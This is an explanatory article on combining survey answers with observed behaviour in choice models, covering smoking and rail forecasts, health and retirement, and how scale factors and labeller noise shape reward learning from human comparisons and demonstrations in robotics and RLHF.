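The raw survey model predicts that cigarettes would gain nine percentage points. With the constants and scale that Buckell and Hess prefer, the gain is 3.5 points. A regulator who worries that publicising the new risk would drive people back to cigarettes could easily decide differently depending on which figure she saw. Because the scenario is imaginary, there are no sales data to test which calibration predicts best.

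The forecast depends mostly on how much people care about years of life, which only the survey measured. Dividing the survey's estimate by a scale factor estimated from prices corrects it only if respondents exaggerated their concern for health and for money by the same proportion. A food experiment described by Haghani and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that they did. Information about health risks affected hypothetical choices more than real ones, while information about taste affected real choices more. If smokers behave like the people in that experiment, even a forecast of 3.5 points is too high.

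Cigarettes' large share reflects addiction, advertising and the number of shops that sell them, and the adjusted constant includes all of these effects. Using the same constant in a forecast assumes that none of these effects will change. Buckell and Hess also warn that if the survey shares are very far from the real ones, the adjustments become so large that the measured attributes hardly affect the predictions.

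### Choosing a source for each attribute

If an analyst doubts that one scale factor can correct every weight, she can use partial pooling, as Brownstone and colleagues did for cars. She must then decide, for each attribute, which source's weight to use in the forecast.

Evidence on hypothetical bias suggests that a survey that disagrees with behavior on some quantities can still be useful for estimating others. In an Australian study that Haghani and colleagues review, survey and behavior gave similar values for time spent in a car, but the survey gave a significantly higher value for time on public transport. In a study of beach visits, the survey got the number of trips wrong but reliably estimated how people respond to price and how much they benefit from access.

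Cherchi and Ortúzar (2011), in *On the Use of Mixed RP/SP Models in Prediction*, explain that separate weights cause difficulty when the analyst makes a forecast, though not when she fits the model. During fitting, each weight only has to fit the data from its own source. But a forecast requires a single utility function, and if she assembles one from parts of both sources, she is using a model that was never fitted to any data. They add that the assembled model may violate the conditions that economic theory places on individual choices, and that a wrong specification can change the forecast a great deal.

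An invented rail example shows how this can happen. All the weights are on the RP scale, with μ estimated from other attributes:

| Weight | From behavior | From the survey | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| An hour of travel | −0.3 | −0.6 | −0.6 (survey) |
| A thousand yen | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 (behavior) |
| Implied value of an hour | 3,000 yen | 3,000 yen | 6,000 yen |

Taking the price weight from behavior and the time weight from the survey can reverse a forecast on which the two sources agree, even though people spend real money in one and the survey varies time more cleanly. An hour is worth 3,000 yen under either source's weights but 6,000 yen under the mixed weights. Suppose the operator makes the train an hour faster and 4,000 yen more expensive. The train's utility changes by −0.1 with the behavioral weights and −0.2 with the survey weights, so the forecast is that it loses passengers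 in both cases. With the mixed weights, the change is +0.2 and the forecast is that it gains passengers.

It is therefore safer to choose one source for a group of attributes that people trade against each other, such as time and cost, than to choose a source for each attribute separately. The analyst also ought to write down her reasons before she sees the forecasts. Good reasons concern the faults described above: whether the attribute varied independently of the others in the market, whether respondents had ever experienced it, and whether a particular answer would make them look virtuous. If these reasons do not settle which source to use, she can run the forecast with each source's weights and report the range.

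Some analysts hope to avoid the choice by modeling how tastes vary from person to person. In *Flexibility without foresight*, Hess and van Cranenburgh (2025) used theoretical arguments and case studies of revealed and stated choices, and found that this did not improve forecasts except when predicting further choices by people already in the sample. This is a reason for caution about the California forecasts, where modeling this variation greatly raised the predicted share of electric cars.

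### Using survey answers to tell people apart

Recalibration and attribute-by-attribute choice both assume that some of the survey's weights are accurate. In *Combining stated and revealed preferences, matched and unmatched* (2025, revised November 2026), Méango, Henry and colleagues assume only that people who differ in ways that matter for the decision also give different answers, even if those answers are badly wrong.

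Their example is whether poor health causes older workers to stop working. Comparing sick people with healthy people is unreliable, because those who fall ill may have been less attached to work anyway. In an invented population, half the workers are attached to their jobs and half are ready to stop:

| | Attached | Ready to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Say they would be out of work in good health | 5% | 30% |
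| Say they would be out of work in poor health | 20% | 70% |
| Are actually out of work in good health | 5% | 25% |
| Are actually out of work in poor health | 15% | 45% |
| Share who fall into poor health | 10% | 20% |

Poor health actually raises the share of people out of work by 10 percentage points among those attached to their work and by 20 among those ready to stop, an average of 15. The survey answers imply effects of 15 and 40 points, an average of 27.5. A simple comparison of behavior also overstates the effect, at 21 points, since 35% of the sick are out of work compared with 14% of the healthy. This gap is too large because people who are ready to stop make up two thirds of the sick but fewer than half of the healthy.

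The analyst can recover the 15 in four steps:

1. Before anyone's health changes, she asks each person how likely they are to be working if their health is good, and if it is poor.
2. She groups people who gave the same pair of answers. In the example, this separates the attached from those ready to stop, even though both groups exaggerate.
3. Once she knows what people did, she works out the share out of work within each group, separately for the sick and the healthy. She uses their actual decisions here and ignores what they had predicted.
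4. She averages these shares across the groups, weighting each group by its share of the whole population. In poor health this gives (15% + 45%)/2 = 30%, and in good health (5% + 25%)/2 = 15%.

The weighting in step 4 is what removes the bias, because a simple comparison weights the groups by their share of the sick in one half and their share of the healthy in the other. In symbols, let $D(x)$ be 1 if a person would be out of work with health $x$, and 0 otherwise. Let $D$ be what she did, $X$ her actual health and $P$ her pair of answers. Then

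$$\mathbb{E}[D(x)] = \sum_p \Pr(P = p)\;\mathbb{E}[D \mid X = x,\, P = p].$$

This works only if, among people of the same underlying type, who falls ill is unrelated to who would stop working. People of different types must also give different answers, and their type must stay the same between the survey and the decision. Finally, for every pair of answers, some of the people who gave it must have fallen ill and some must not have.

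The requirement that answers differ by type is the most demanding. If people who were ready to stop gave the same answers as the attached to sound hard-working, the analyst would see a single group, and her estimate would return to 21 points. Vague answers can also make the survey uninformative. Méango and colleagues prove that if each answer gives only a range, such as 80% to 100%, the survey generally doesn't help narrow the possible effects, unless everyone in the same range and state of health made the same decision or the analyst adds assumptions.

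They tested the method on the Health and Retirement Study, which interviews a large sample of Americans every two years. In 2016, some participants under 65 said how likely they were to be working in two years under different states of health. In 2018, the study recorded their actual health and whether they were working. The estimated probabilities of being out of work were as follows, with standard errors for the effect in brackets:

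| | Good health | Poor health | Effect, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated answers alone | 14.3% | 38.5% | 24.2 (0.9) |
| Behavior alone | 15.2% | 31.0% | 15.8 (1.5) |
| Behavior, with stated answers as a control | 17.6% | 31.3% | 13.8 (4.2) |

People predicted their behavior in good health quite accurately but overestimated how readily they would stop working if they became ill. The gap was largest near retirement. Among those aged 60 to 65, stated answers implied an effect of 24.9 points, while behavior alone implied 10.8. The combined estimate was 11.6, but its standard error of 9.2 makes it too imprecise to be very informative.

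Adding the control changed the behavioral estimate by only two points, well within its margin of error. Méango and colleagues conclude that, provided their assumptions hold, hypothetical bias was a bigger problem here than hidden differences between the sick and the healthy. They add that the similarity of the two behavioral estimates does not validate those assumptions. The estimates could also be similar because the answers were poor at separating types of people, in which case controlling for them would change little. At least half of the respondents gave a 100% chance of working in good health, so only their answers about poor health could reveal differences among them. The answers did contain some relevant information, though. People who later fell ill had reported a chance of working five to seven points lower than others had, whatever state of health the question described.

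The method does not always require survey answers and decisions from the same people, which matters because most surveys and records cannot be linked. Without a link, the analyst knows how many sick people stopped working and how the sick answered the survey, but not which answers came from those who stopped. Méango and colleagues therefore calculate the smallest and largest effects that any pairing of answers with decisions would allow. When they ignored the links in their own data and used only gender to connect the two sources, the 95% confidence region for the effect ran from about 4 to 23 points. This range is wide, but it excludes both zero and the 24 points implied by taking the answers literally.

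The method cannot forecast anything new. Step 3 needs people who were actually in poor health. The rail operator could not have used survey answers in this way, because nobody had yet travelled on a line with 13 high-grade trains a day. Forecasting the use of an option that does not exist requires trusting at least some of what people say they would do.

### Predicting choices and acting for someone's good

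So far, the aim has been to predict what people will do or estimate what makes them do it, so behavior is the natural standard and a survey answer that differs from it counts as an error. Someone who wants to act for people's good may see the disagreement differently. In *Smaller Cigarette Pack as a Commitment to Smoke Less*, 230 smokers, or 39% of the sample, said they would like to quit. A doctor should take those answers into account, although a forecaster of cigarette sales can ignore them unless they help predict who will stop.

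Beshears, Choi, Laibson and Madrian (2008), in *How are preferences revealed?*, distinguish the preferences that would explain a person's actions from those that represent her actual interests. They expect the two to diverge most when people choose passively, when the options are complicated or unfamiliar, when someone is marketing to them, and when costs and benefits fall at different times. Smoking meets several of these conditions, so on this view a smoker's calm statement about how she wants to live can be better evidence of her interests than a pack she buys during a craving.

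The strongest objection to relying on reflective statements is that people can make them without giving anything up. A smoker who says she would like to quit has not had to weigh that wish against the pleasure of smoking or the misery of withdrawal, and she knows which answer people approve of. Someone must also decide which statements are reflective, and an adviser will be tempted to count the ones she agrees with and dismiss the others as hasty. Choices at least have the advantage that the person who made them had to accept their downsides.

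People who trust behavior over survey answers have to explain which behavior they mean. Suppose a smoker pays more per cigarette to buy small packs so that she will smoke less, then buys a second pack the same evening. Both purchases are real choices, and they conflict. An observer needs something besides her purchases to tell which one reflects what she wants, and asking her is an obvious place to start. If she says she wants to smoke less, the extra money she paid for small packs supports her answer. This addresses part of the objection that people lose nothing by answering a survey inaccurately.

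Even when the sole aim is forecasting, past behavior is reliable only while circumstances stay the same. If a new treatment made quitting easy, the 39% might predict future sales better than last year's purchases would.

Some of the dispute comes from treating all statements alike. The retirement survey asked people to predict what they would do. Those in poor health kept working more often than they had predicted, and behavior is the right standard for judging those predictions wrong. The smokers were asked what they would like. A smoker who wants to quit but keeps smoking has not mispredicted anything, so it would be a mistake to call the difference hypothetical bias.

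A wrong prediction doesn't show what is good for someone either. Some of the sick workers may have enjoyed their jobs more than they expected, while others may have needed the money or the health insurance. The first group would gain nothing from a policy that made it easier to stop work, and the second might gain a lot, yet both appear in the data as people who said one thing and did another. To tell them apart, researchers would need to ask another question, such as whether they would stop if they could afford to.

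An analyst can often use one set of weights to predict behavior and another to judge what is good for people. For example, she can use a model calibrated to behavior to predict how many smokers will switch products, then use the health and money trade-offs they endorse on reflection to judge whether switching is good for them. This approach works less well when one set of weights must serve both purposes, as when a user feed or an AI agent predicts what a person will choose and then acts on the prediction.

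## Comparisons and demonstrations as noisy choices under one reward

Thirty years after Ben-Akiva and Morikawa published their joint likelihood, robotics researchers arrived at nearly the same formula from another direction. People give robots many kinds of feedback, and researchers had worked out how to learn a reward from each kind more or less separately. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed treating all of it as choices. (This Jeon is not the co-author of the moose-hunting study.)

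### Feedback as a choice from a set

To interpret feedback as a choice, a developer has to work out which options the person had and which robot behavior each option leads to. Someone who switches a robot off could have left it running, so she presumably preferred stopping to whatever the robot was about to do. Jeon and colleagues treat spoken instructions, physical corrections and even the state of a room in the same way. For example, if a carpet lies on the shortest path but nobody has walked on it, people have probably been choosing to walk around it.

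Comparisons and demonstrations are the simplest cases. Write $r(\xi)$ for the reward of a behavior $\xi$, such as a route across a room. For a comparison, $P(\xi_A \succ \xi_B)$ is the familiar two-option logit, with a scale factor $\mu_C$. In a demonstration, the person chooses from the set $\Xi$ of all the behaviors she could have produced:

$$P(\xi_D) = \frac{\exp(\mu_D\, r(\xi_D))}{\sum_{\xi \in \Xi} \exp(\mu_D\, r(\xi))}$$

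If the pieces of feedback are independent given the reward, their joint probability is the product:

$$P(\text{data} \mid r) = \prod_{\text{comparisons}} P(\xi_A \succ \xi_B) \prod_{\text{demonstrations}} P(\xi_D)$$

The logarithm of this product is the transport planners' joint log-likelihood with $r$ in place of $\theta \cdot x$ and without the source-specific terms. Each kind of feedback also has its own scale factor, which Jeon and colleagues write as β and call the rationality coefficient.

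Suppose a robot doesn't know whether its owner minds it driving over a rug. If she minds, the reward is 2 for going around the rug, 1 for clipping the corner and 0 for driving straight across. If she doesn't, the reward is 0 for all three. She demonstrates going around, with $\mu_D$ at 0.5, and later says she prefers a video of the robot going around to one of it driving across, with $\mu_C$ at 2. If she minds, the demonstration has a probability of 51% and the comparison 98%, which multiply to 0.50. If she doesn't, the probabilities are 33% and 50%, which multiply to 0.17. A robot that started with even odds should be about 75% sure that she minds.

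Demonstrators aren't given a list of options, so the developer has to guess which behaviours were available to them. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can lead to a wrong reward. For example, a demonstrator whose joystick can't make tight turns will seem to prefer wide ones. Revealed-preference analysts have the same problem when a man who doesn't drive because he has no licence seems to dislike cars.

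The independence assumption is also doubtful because one person usually gives many pieces of feedback, as in the commuter studies. Jeon and colleagues add that when people can choose which kind of feedback to give, their choice is itself informative. Someone who hits the off switch when she could have nudged the robot's arm has probably seen something worse than a slightly clumsy movement, and the simple product omits this information.

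### What the rationality coefficient measures

Jeon and colleagues derive the logit formula from the idea that people settle for options that are good enough. Suppose a person's choices fall short of the best available reward by ε on average. Of all the patterns of choice with that average shortfall, the logit has the highest entropy, and in that sense it adds no further assumptions about the person. Each ε corresponds to one μ, and a larger ε means a smaller μ.

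Economists derive the same formula from Gumbel noise, which represents everything the analyst failed to measure. They therefore think μ partly reflects the analyst's ignorance, while researchers in the other field think it reflects the person's competence. Choices alone can't show which interpretation is right. The economists' interpretation seems the safer default, since the survey responses in the Californian car study looked much less noisy once the researchers let tastes vary.

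Some AI papers use the inverse of μ and call it the temperature. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) shows that doubling the temperature has the same effect as halving every difference in reward, so a labeller who would have judged a pair correctly 90% of the time judges it correctly only 75% of the time.

### Choosing a whole route or one step at a time

The match with choice modelling is exact when a person chooses among whole behaviors. But someone steering a robot chooses one action at a time. The usual model gives her a logit choice at every step, based on the value $Q$ of each action $a$ in her current situation $s$:

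$$P(a \mid s) = \exp\big(\mu\,[Q(s,a) - V(s)]\big)$$

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}[V(s')], \qquad V(s) = \frac{1}{\mu} \ln \sum_a \exp(\mu\, Q(s,a))$$

$Q$ is the immediate reward plus the expected value of the next situation, $s'$. $V$ is the value of a situation, given that she will keep making noisy choices. Economists call this a dynamic discrete choice model, and Rawat links McFadden's logit, through such models, to the methods AI researchers use to learn from demonstrations.

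If every action has a certain outcome, the two models agree. The log-probability of each step is $\mu(Q - V)$, and $Q$ equals the step's reward plus the next situation's $V$. Adding up the steps of a route therefore cancels every $V$ except the first, which leaves

$$\ln P(\xi) = \mu\, r(\xi) - \mu V(s_0).$$

Since $\exp(\mu V(s_0))$ is the sum of $\exp(\mu\, r)$ over all routes from the start, this equals the logit over whole routes. The equality holds for writing because each typed word appears exactly as chosen.

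When outcomes are partly random, the cancellation fails, and the whole-route model's predictions can be badly wrong. Suppose a person can take a safe reward of 1 or a gamble that pays 5 one time in ten and nothing otherwise. With μ at 1, the step-by-step model compares 1 with an expected 0.5 and predicts that she takes the safe reward 62% of the time. The whole-route model lists three routes, "safe", "gamble and win" and "gamble and lose", as though she could choose to win. It gives "gamble and win" a probability of 98% and "safe" less than 2%. A developer who used this model and saw her take the safe reward would conclude that the prize was worth little to her. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, use the step-by-step version for this reason, and *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*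 (2026) also treats demonstrations as choices of single actions.

Jeon and colleagues mention a variant that values each action as if the person will act perfectly from the next step on. Under that assumption, the terms don't cancel even when outcomes are certain. It therefore takes some care to use a coefficient from one version of the model in another, or to compare it with a coefficient from comparison data.

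### Testing separate scales for each kind of feedback

Jeon and colleagues allowed for separate scale factors but did not estimate them, and the people in their experiments on combining feedback never made mistakes. Ghosal and colleagues directly tested whether it does any harm to set μ to 1, or to some other constant, for every kind of feedback, as most earlier work had done.

Ghosal and colleagues simulated a person moving around a ten-by-ten grid of tiles in four colors towards a goal in one corner. Each color has its own reward, and the robot has to infer all four. They fixed the overall size of the reward and considered only 1,000 candidate rewards, so they could calculate the probability of each one exactly. The person gave five pieces of feedback of one kind: demonstrations, comparisons, or decisions about when to stop the robot.

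One version of the robot used a μ of 1, another used the true value, and a third estimated μ in a calibration phase. In that phase, the person gave feedback on four other rewards that the robot had been given, so it only had to find the μ that made the person's choices most probable. The outcome measure was regret, which is 0 if the inferred reward leads to behavior as good as the true reward would, and 1 if it leads to behavior no better than random.

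The calibrated robot did about as well as the one that knew the truth. The robot that assumed a μ of 1 did much worse when the feedback was very noisy, but not much worse when it was more consistent than assumed.

A small example shows why overestimating μ does more harm than underestimating it. Suppose the robot is deciding whether red tiles are better than blue by 1 or worse by 1, and it asks the person five times. Each "red" answer multiplies the odds in favor of red by $e^{\mu}$, and each "blue" answer divides them by the same amount. If the person's true μ is 0.1, her answers are barely better than coin flips, and most of the five will be wrong about 45% of the time. Suppose blue is better, but she answers "red" three times and "blue" twice. With the right μ, the robot puts the odds on red at 1.1 to 1, so it remains nearly undecided, which is harmless. If it assumes a μ of 10, it puts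 them at 22,000 to 1. Now suppose her true μ is 10 and she answers "blue" all five times, but the robot assumes 0.1. It puts the odds on blue at 1.6 to 1, so it favors the right color but with far too little confidence.

Ghosal and colleagues prove the general version, that the probability of a mistaken choice under the true reward shrinks exponentially as the assumed μ rises. They also offer a proof that assuming a low μ does no harm when the person is perfectly rational, because the true reward is then still a best-fitting one. This proof fails because it shows only that the person's choice ranks first under the true reward. The same choice may rank first by a wider margin under another reward, which would then fit better. The simulations are better evidence for the claim.

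They advise guessing low when in doubt. It is less clear how far this applies to language models, because the experiment fixed the size of the reward, which neural reward models usually leave free. If a developer fits one to comparisons alone and assumes a μ of 1 when the truth is 0.1, the fitted rewards come out a tenth as large but rank the answers the same. The advice should still apply when something else fixes the size of the reward, such as a strong prior or, in a pooled model, a second source of feedback.

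### When comparisons tell more than demonstrations

Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations give a robot more information than comparisons when people are consistent, but less when they are erratic, even when both kinds of feedback have the same μ. A demonstration can be more informative because it picks one behavior out of thousands, while a comparison picks one out of two. When Jeon and colleagues let a robot pick its own questions, demonstrations were the better choice at first and comparisons were useful later for fine-tuning, but that robot assumed error-free feedback.

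A comparison can be more informative than a demonstration because it limits the person's options. Most routes across a grid reveal little about whether someone prefers red to blue, and an erratic demonstrator will often take one of them. A comparison can make the person choose between the two most revealing routes. But the robot has to know what to ask about. If ten things are unknown, a comparison may concern one that the person doesn't care about, while a good demonstration covers whatever matters to her.

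Scale factors therefore affect which questions the robot asks as well as how it interprets the answers. In one simulation, the true values were 0.1 for demonstrations, 1 for stops and 10 for comparisons, and the robot assumed 1 for all three. Correcting the values it used to choose questions made a large difference, because it had been undervaluing comparisons. So underestimating a scale factor is not always safe when the robot can choose among several kinds of feedback. In another simulation, the robot assumed 10 when the true values were 1 or less, and correcting the values it used to interpret answers mattered more.

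### Biases that a scale factor cannot absorb

People also make systematic errors. Ghosal and colleagues simulated three such biases in demonstrations: shortsightedness, a focus on the most intense moment of an experience, and optimism or pessimism about how actions will turn out. A robot can still treat these biases as noise by fitting a low μ, even though they aren't random.

Fitting μ worked fairly well for the first two biases. For a person with both, regret averaged 0.37 when the robot assumed a μ of 1, 0.11 when it fitted μ, and 0.05 when it had a perfect model of the biases. Fitting μ did not help with optimism. The best-fitting μ varied with the reward, so the value the robot learned in calibration was wrong for the task. When the optimism was extreme, no combination of reward and μ came close to describing the person's behavior.

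A good fit also did not guarantee that the robot could learn the reward. A logit model described extremely shortsighted people well, but about equally well under every candidate reward, so their routes barely helped the robot identify the true one.

Optimism is another case where a second kind of feedback helps. If someone misjudges where her actions will lead, she will plan bad routes, but the misjudgment doesn't affect how she compares two finished routes. In choice modellers' terms, this is a source-specific bias, which a μ for demonstrations would only model as noise.

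### Seven people on a slippery grid

In addition to running simulations in which feedback types differ in noise, Ghosal and colleagues tried the method on seven people, who each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards. The rewards were shown on the screen, so participants didn't have to consult their own preferences. For each reward, the researchers estimated μ from the data for the other four.

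Fitting μ improved what the robot learned from demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), where people were already close to perfect. The gain was clearest when the robot could choose which kind of feedback to use (p = 0.0001).

The researchers built the difference in noise into the study. Demonstrators had to steer at six moves a second with a marker that kept sliding if they hesitated, while people making comparisons had unlimited time and a count of the steps spent on each color. The study therefore shows that separate scales help when one task is much harder than the other, but not how often that happens in practice. The p-values are also probably too small. The error bars treat 35 trials from seven people as 35 independent observations, and if the tests do the same, they have the same error that the commuter studies had to correct.

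### Noise that varies by labeller and by question

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) reviews a growing set of models in which each labeller has her own rationality coefficient. It notes that a single coefficient per labeller is restrictive, because she may be reliable on some prompts and much less so on others. Newer models let the coefficient depend on the type of prompt or on the labeller's background.

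Some of these models also assign questions to labellers. A labeller's answer provides $\mu^2 p(1-p)$ of information about a reward gap $d$, where $p = 1/(1+e^{-\mu d})$ is the probability that she picks the better option. On an evenly matched pair, this grows with the square of $\mu$, as it did for whole sources. But on a pair with a gap of 1, a labeller with a $\mu$ of 4 provides only 1.4 times as much information as one with a $\mu$ of 1, because her answer is almost certain in advance. A developer who knows which labellers are most consistent therefore learns more by giving them the closely matched pairs.

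*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) models an unreliable labeller either with a scale factor, μ, or as someone who pays full attention to some questions and answers the rest at random. A labeller who answers at random a fifth of the time will get even the easiest pair wrong one time in ten, while one with a moderately low μ will get very easy pairs right almost every time. An employer could tell the two apart with golden questions, whose answers are already known, if some of them are very easy. The distinction matters for pooling, because a few lapses on easy pairs can lower a labeller's fitted μ and make her look worse on hard pairs than she is.

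Evidence on how noise affects different kinds of feedback still comes mainly from simulation. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, generated six kinds of feedback for ten control tasks, such as making a simulated creature run. As they added noise, rewards learned from ratings and comparisons lost much of their correlation with the true reward. Rewards learned from demonstrations started with a lower correlation and lost less. A learned reward's correlation with the true reward did not reliably predict how well a system trained on the learned reward performed, and moderate noise sometimes improved performance.

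Noise levels are hard to equate across feedback types. Metz and colleagues perturbed ratings as a fraction of the ten-point scale and demonstrations in proportion to how much states and actions normally vary, so part of the difference may come from those definitions. They also averaged six separately trained reward models. The average matched the best single type in one running task but did no better than a typical one in a walking task. Averaging differs from pooling, which fits one reward to all the data.

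### Relaxing the logit assumption

Everything so far assumes that choice probabilities follow the logit curve. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that non-Gumbel noise leads to other training objectives. In *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, Kallus (2025) drops the logit assumption and estimates the curve from the labels. He assumes only that the probability of preferring A to B depends on A's reward minus B's, and that increasing this difference never lowers the probability.

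Even if the curve is unknown, labels on at least three sufficiently varied answers to a prompt determine the reward gaps up to one common factor, which is again the scale. A flatter curve could offset a stretch in the gaps, but the gaps must also add up: if A beats B by $u$ and B beats C by $v$, then A beats C by $u + v$. The only kind of stretching that preserves this is multiplying every gap by the same number.

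Kallus tested this on simulated labellers whose choices barely respond to small gaps in reward. In the most extreme setting, an answer that is better by 1 wins 56% of the time and one that is better by 2 wins 94%. Under a logit, doubling the gap would raise the win rate only from 56% to 62%. He compared his methods with direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model and assumes the logit. All of them did well when the logit was correct. As the labellers' choices departed further from the logit, direct preference optimization did worse, while the best of his methods continued to do well.

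A small experiment with a language model gave similar results, although a reward model supplied the preferences and there were only four repetitions. The evidence so far shows that a wrong curve can do damage, but not how wrong the logit is for real labellers. A developer with several sources of comparisons could give each source its own curve, which would account for lapses as well as differences in scale. Kallus's assumption that the curve is the same for every pair would still have to hold within each source.

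### A joint likelihood with room for bias

Ghosal and colleagues estimated μ by giving people a reward that the robot already knew. They admit that this is hard to arrange outside a laboratory. Choice modellers instead estimate the ratio of the scales from attributes that the two sources share. Putting the two literatures together suggests the following likelihood for reward learning, which is an inference and which none of the experiments above tests:

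$$L = \sum_{\text{comparisons}} \ln \sigma\big(r_\theta(y_w) - r_\theta(y_l) + \gamma\,[z(y_w) - z(y_l)]\big) + \sum_{\text{demonstrations}} \ln \frac{\exp(\mu\,[r_\theta(y) + \alpha\, w(y)])}{\sum_{y'} \exp(\mu\,[r_\theta(y') + \alpha\, w(y')])}$$

The function $\sigma(t)$ is $1/(1+e^{-t})$, $y_w$ is the answer the labeller preferred, and $y_l$ is the other answer. Comparisons and demonstrations share the reward $r_\theta$, with a scale of 1 for comparisons and μ for demonstrations. The term $\gamma z$ is a bias that affects only labellers, such as a preference for longer answers, and $\alpha w$ is one that affects only demonstrators, such as avoiding words they can't spell. The developer trains the final system on $r_\theta$ and leaves out both biases, just as the rail forecasters left out the survey's constants.

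Suppose that a unit of quality is worth 2 and that every extra 100 words is truly worth 0.1, but labellers are impressed by length and add 0.4:

| | Quality | 100 extra words |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 2 | 0.1 |
| Fitted to comparisons | 2 | 0.5 |
| Fitted to demonstrations | 0.5 | 0.025 |
| Demonstrations, divided by 0.25 | 2 | 0.1 |

The ratio of the two quality weights gives the scale ratio, 0.5/2 = 0.25. Dividing the demonstration weights by 0.25 gives a length weight of 0.1. The length weight in the comparisons is 0.4 higher, and that difference is $\gamma$.

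This works only because the developer assumed demonstrators have no length bias. Paid writers may well keep their answers short to save time. If this bias is −0.3 per 100 words, the same calculation gives a "true" length weight of −0.2, and she trains a system to answer too briefly. As with the survey and the ticket records, the data show only how far the two sources differ. To find out which one is biased, she needs outside evidence, such as what happens when writers get more time.

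The sum over $y'$ is also a problem because the developer can't list every possible answer and has to use a sample. If the sampled alternatives come from a language model that tends to write long answers, the human writers will seem to dislike length unless she corrects for how she drew the sample. Similarly, random samples of vehicles made Californians seem to strongly prefer new cars.

Calibration on a known reward has one clear advantage over this approach, which is that an odd choice has to be a mistake or a bias. In the joint likelihood it might also be a difference in taste, an ambiguity that Hess and Rose found in models where people differ in scale. On the other hand, people who follow a score on a screen don't have to work out what they want, so they may be more consistent in calibration than they are about their own preferences. The calibrated μ could then be too high, a more harmful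 error than setting it too low. A developer who can use both methods could use golden questions to check a scale ratio estimated from overlap.

### When the size of the reward matters

The size of the rewards makes no difference to a system that picks the best of ten answers, but it does in RLHF, which penalizes distance from the starting model $\pi_0$. Rawat gives the solution to that training problem:

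$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, \exp\big(r(y)/\lambda\big)$$

The reward and the penalty weight λ affect the trained model only through their ratio, so doubling the reward has the same effect as halving λ. Suppose the starting model gives answer A 20% of the time and answer B 80%, and A's reward is higher by 1. With λ at 1, training raises A's share to 40%. If the rewards were twice as large, or λ were 0.5, A's share would rise to 65%. If noisy labels reduced the fitted gap to 0.25, with λ still at 1, it would rise only to 24%.

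Under the same formula, a small bias left in the reward can have a large effect after training. If the labellers' bonus of 0.4 per 100 words stays in the reward and λ is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of an answer that is 200 words longer by $e^8$, or about 3,000.

Developers can avoid the problem of the rewards' overall size by fixing how far, on average, the trained model may move from the starting one, and then searching for the λ that moves it exactly that far, as Kallus does. If the rewards double, λ doubles too, and the trained model stays the same.

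The search can only correct a factor that applies to every reward, though. If labellers are consistent about style but four times noisier about medical advice, the fitted gaps for medical answers will be a quarter of their proper size. In the example above, setting λ to 1 moves style from 20% to 40% but medicine only from 20% to 24%, although people care about both equally. No single λ fixes this, but a separate scale factor for each type of prompt would. The developer can estimate those factors only if something, such as the weight on clarity, is the same for both types.

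## Algorithms that train one reward on comparisons and demonstrations

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues trained one reward on both comparisons and demonstrations in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018). Their agent first learned to imitate recordings of a person playing a video game. People then compared clips of the agent's own play, and a neural network learned a reward from their answers. The researchers also generated comparisons automatically by ranking the demonstrations above the agent's play. In *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment* (2024), Li, Zeng and colleagues report that using both kinds of feedback typically worked substantially better than using either alone.

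Automatic rankings require no human labeling, and some later designs rely on them heavily. But they reflect the developer's assumption that the demonstrator plays better than the agent, not choices that anyone made. That assumption is usually true early in training but may be false by the end. If the agent comes to outperform the demonstrator, it can lose reward for whatever it does better.

### Demonstrations as a rough prior

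A robot arm with seven joints is hard to steer, so people tend to give poor demonstrations with it. They can easily say which of two movements they prefer, but each answer carries at most one bit of information. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) proposed DemPref, which first uses demonstrations to find the right region of possible rewards, then uses comparisons to search within it. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) developed the method further.

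The reward in DemPref is a weighted sum, $\theta \cdot x(\xi)$, as in the transport models. Here $x(\xi)$ lists features of a movement $\xi$ that the developer chose in advance, and θ has a length of at most 1. Before any feedback, the robot treats every such θ as equally likely. It then learns in three steps:

1. The person gives a few demonstrations $\xi_1, \xi_2, \dots$, and the robot makes each θ more or less probable according to how highly it scores them:

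$$P(\theta \mid \text{demonstrations}) \propto P(\theta)\,\exp\Big(\mu_D\;\theta \cdot \sum_n x(\xi_n)\Big)$$

2. The robot looks for two movements whose comparison would rule out as many of the remaining rewards as possible, and asks the person which she prefers.
3. It updates the probabilities using her answer and goes back to step 2.

In the full 2019 version, the person ranks the two new movements and her own demonstration. If she ranks a new one first, it replaces the demonstration in the next question. She can therefore overrule her own behavior, which few other designs allow.

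DemPref is a joint model of demonstrations and comparisons, although it uses them in stages. Bayes' rule multiplies the probabilities of all the feedback, so the same demonstrations and answers would lead to the same conclusion in any order. The order matters only because the robot chooses its questions based on what it has already learned. Bıyık and colleagues prove that collecting demonstrations first gives the robot the most information.

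They also changed how the robot picks questions. A robot unsure whether a car should merge at 20 or 30 miles an hour might try to halve the range by asking about 24.9 versus 25.1, which nobody can answer. Their rule favors questions whose answer the robot cannot predict but the person knows.

In the 2019 simulations, DemPref learned more efficiently than a standard method using comparisons alone. Palan and colleagues then had 15 people each spend about half an hour teaching a real robot arm to reach for things. Participants rated the arm as more successful when it was trained with DemPref than with a method using only demonstrations, and they preferred using DemPref. Combining the two sources therefore worked better than using either alone, though the evidence for each comes from a different experiment and different measures.

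The developer has to supply the noise levels. Bıyık and colleagues call $\mu_D$ a hyperparameter, a number set by hand before training. Comparisons had their own scale factor in the 2019 paper, but Palan and colleagues then replace the logit curve with a simpler approximation, which in effect fixes that factor at 1.

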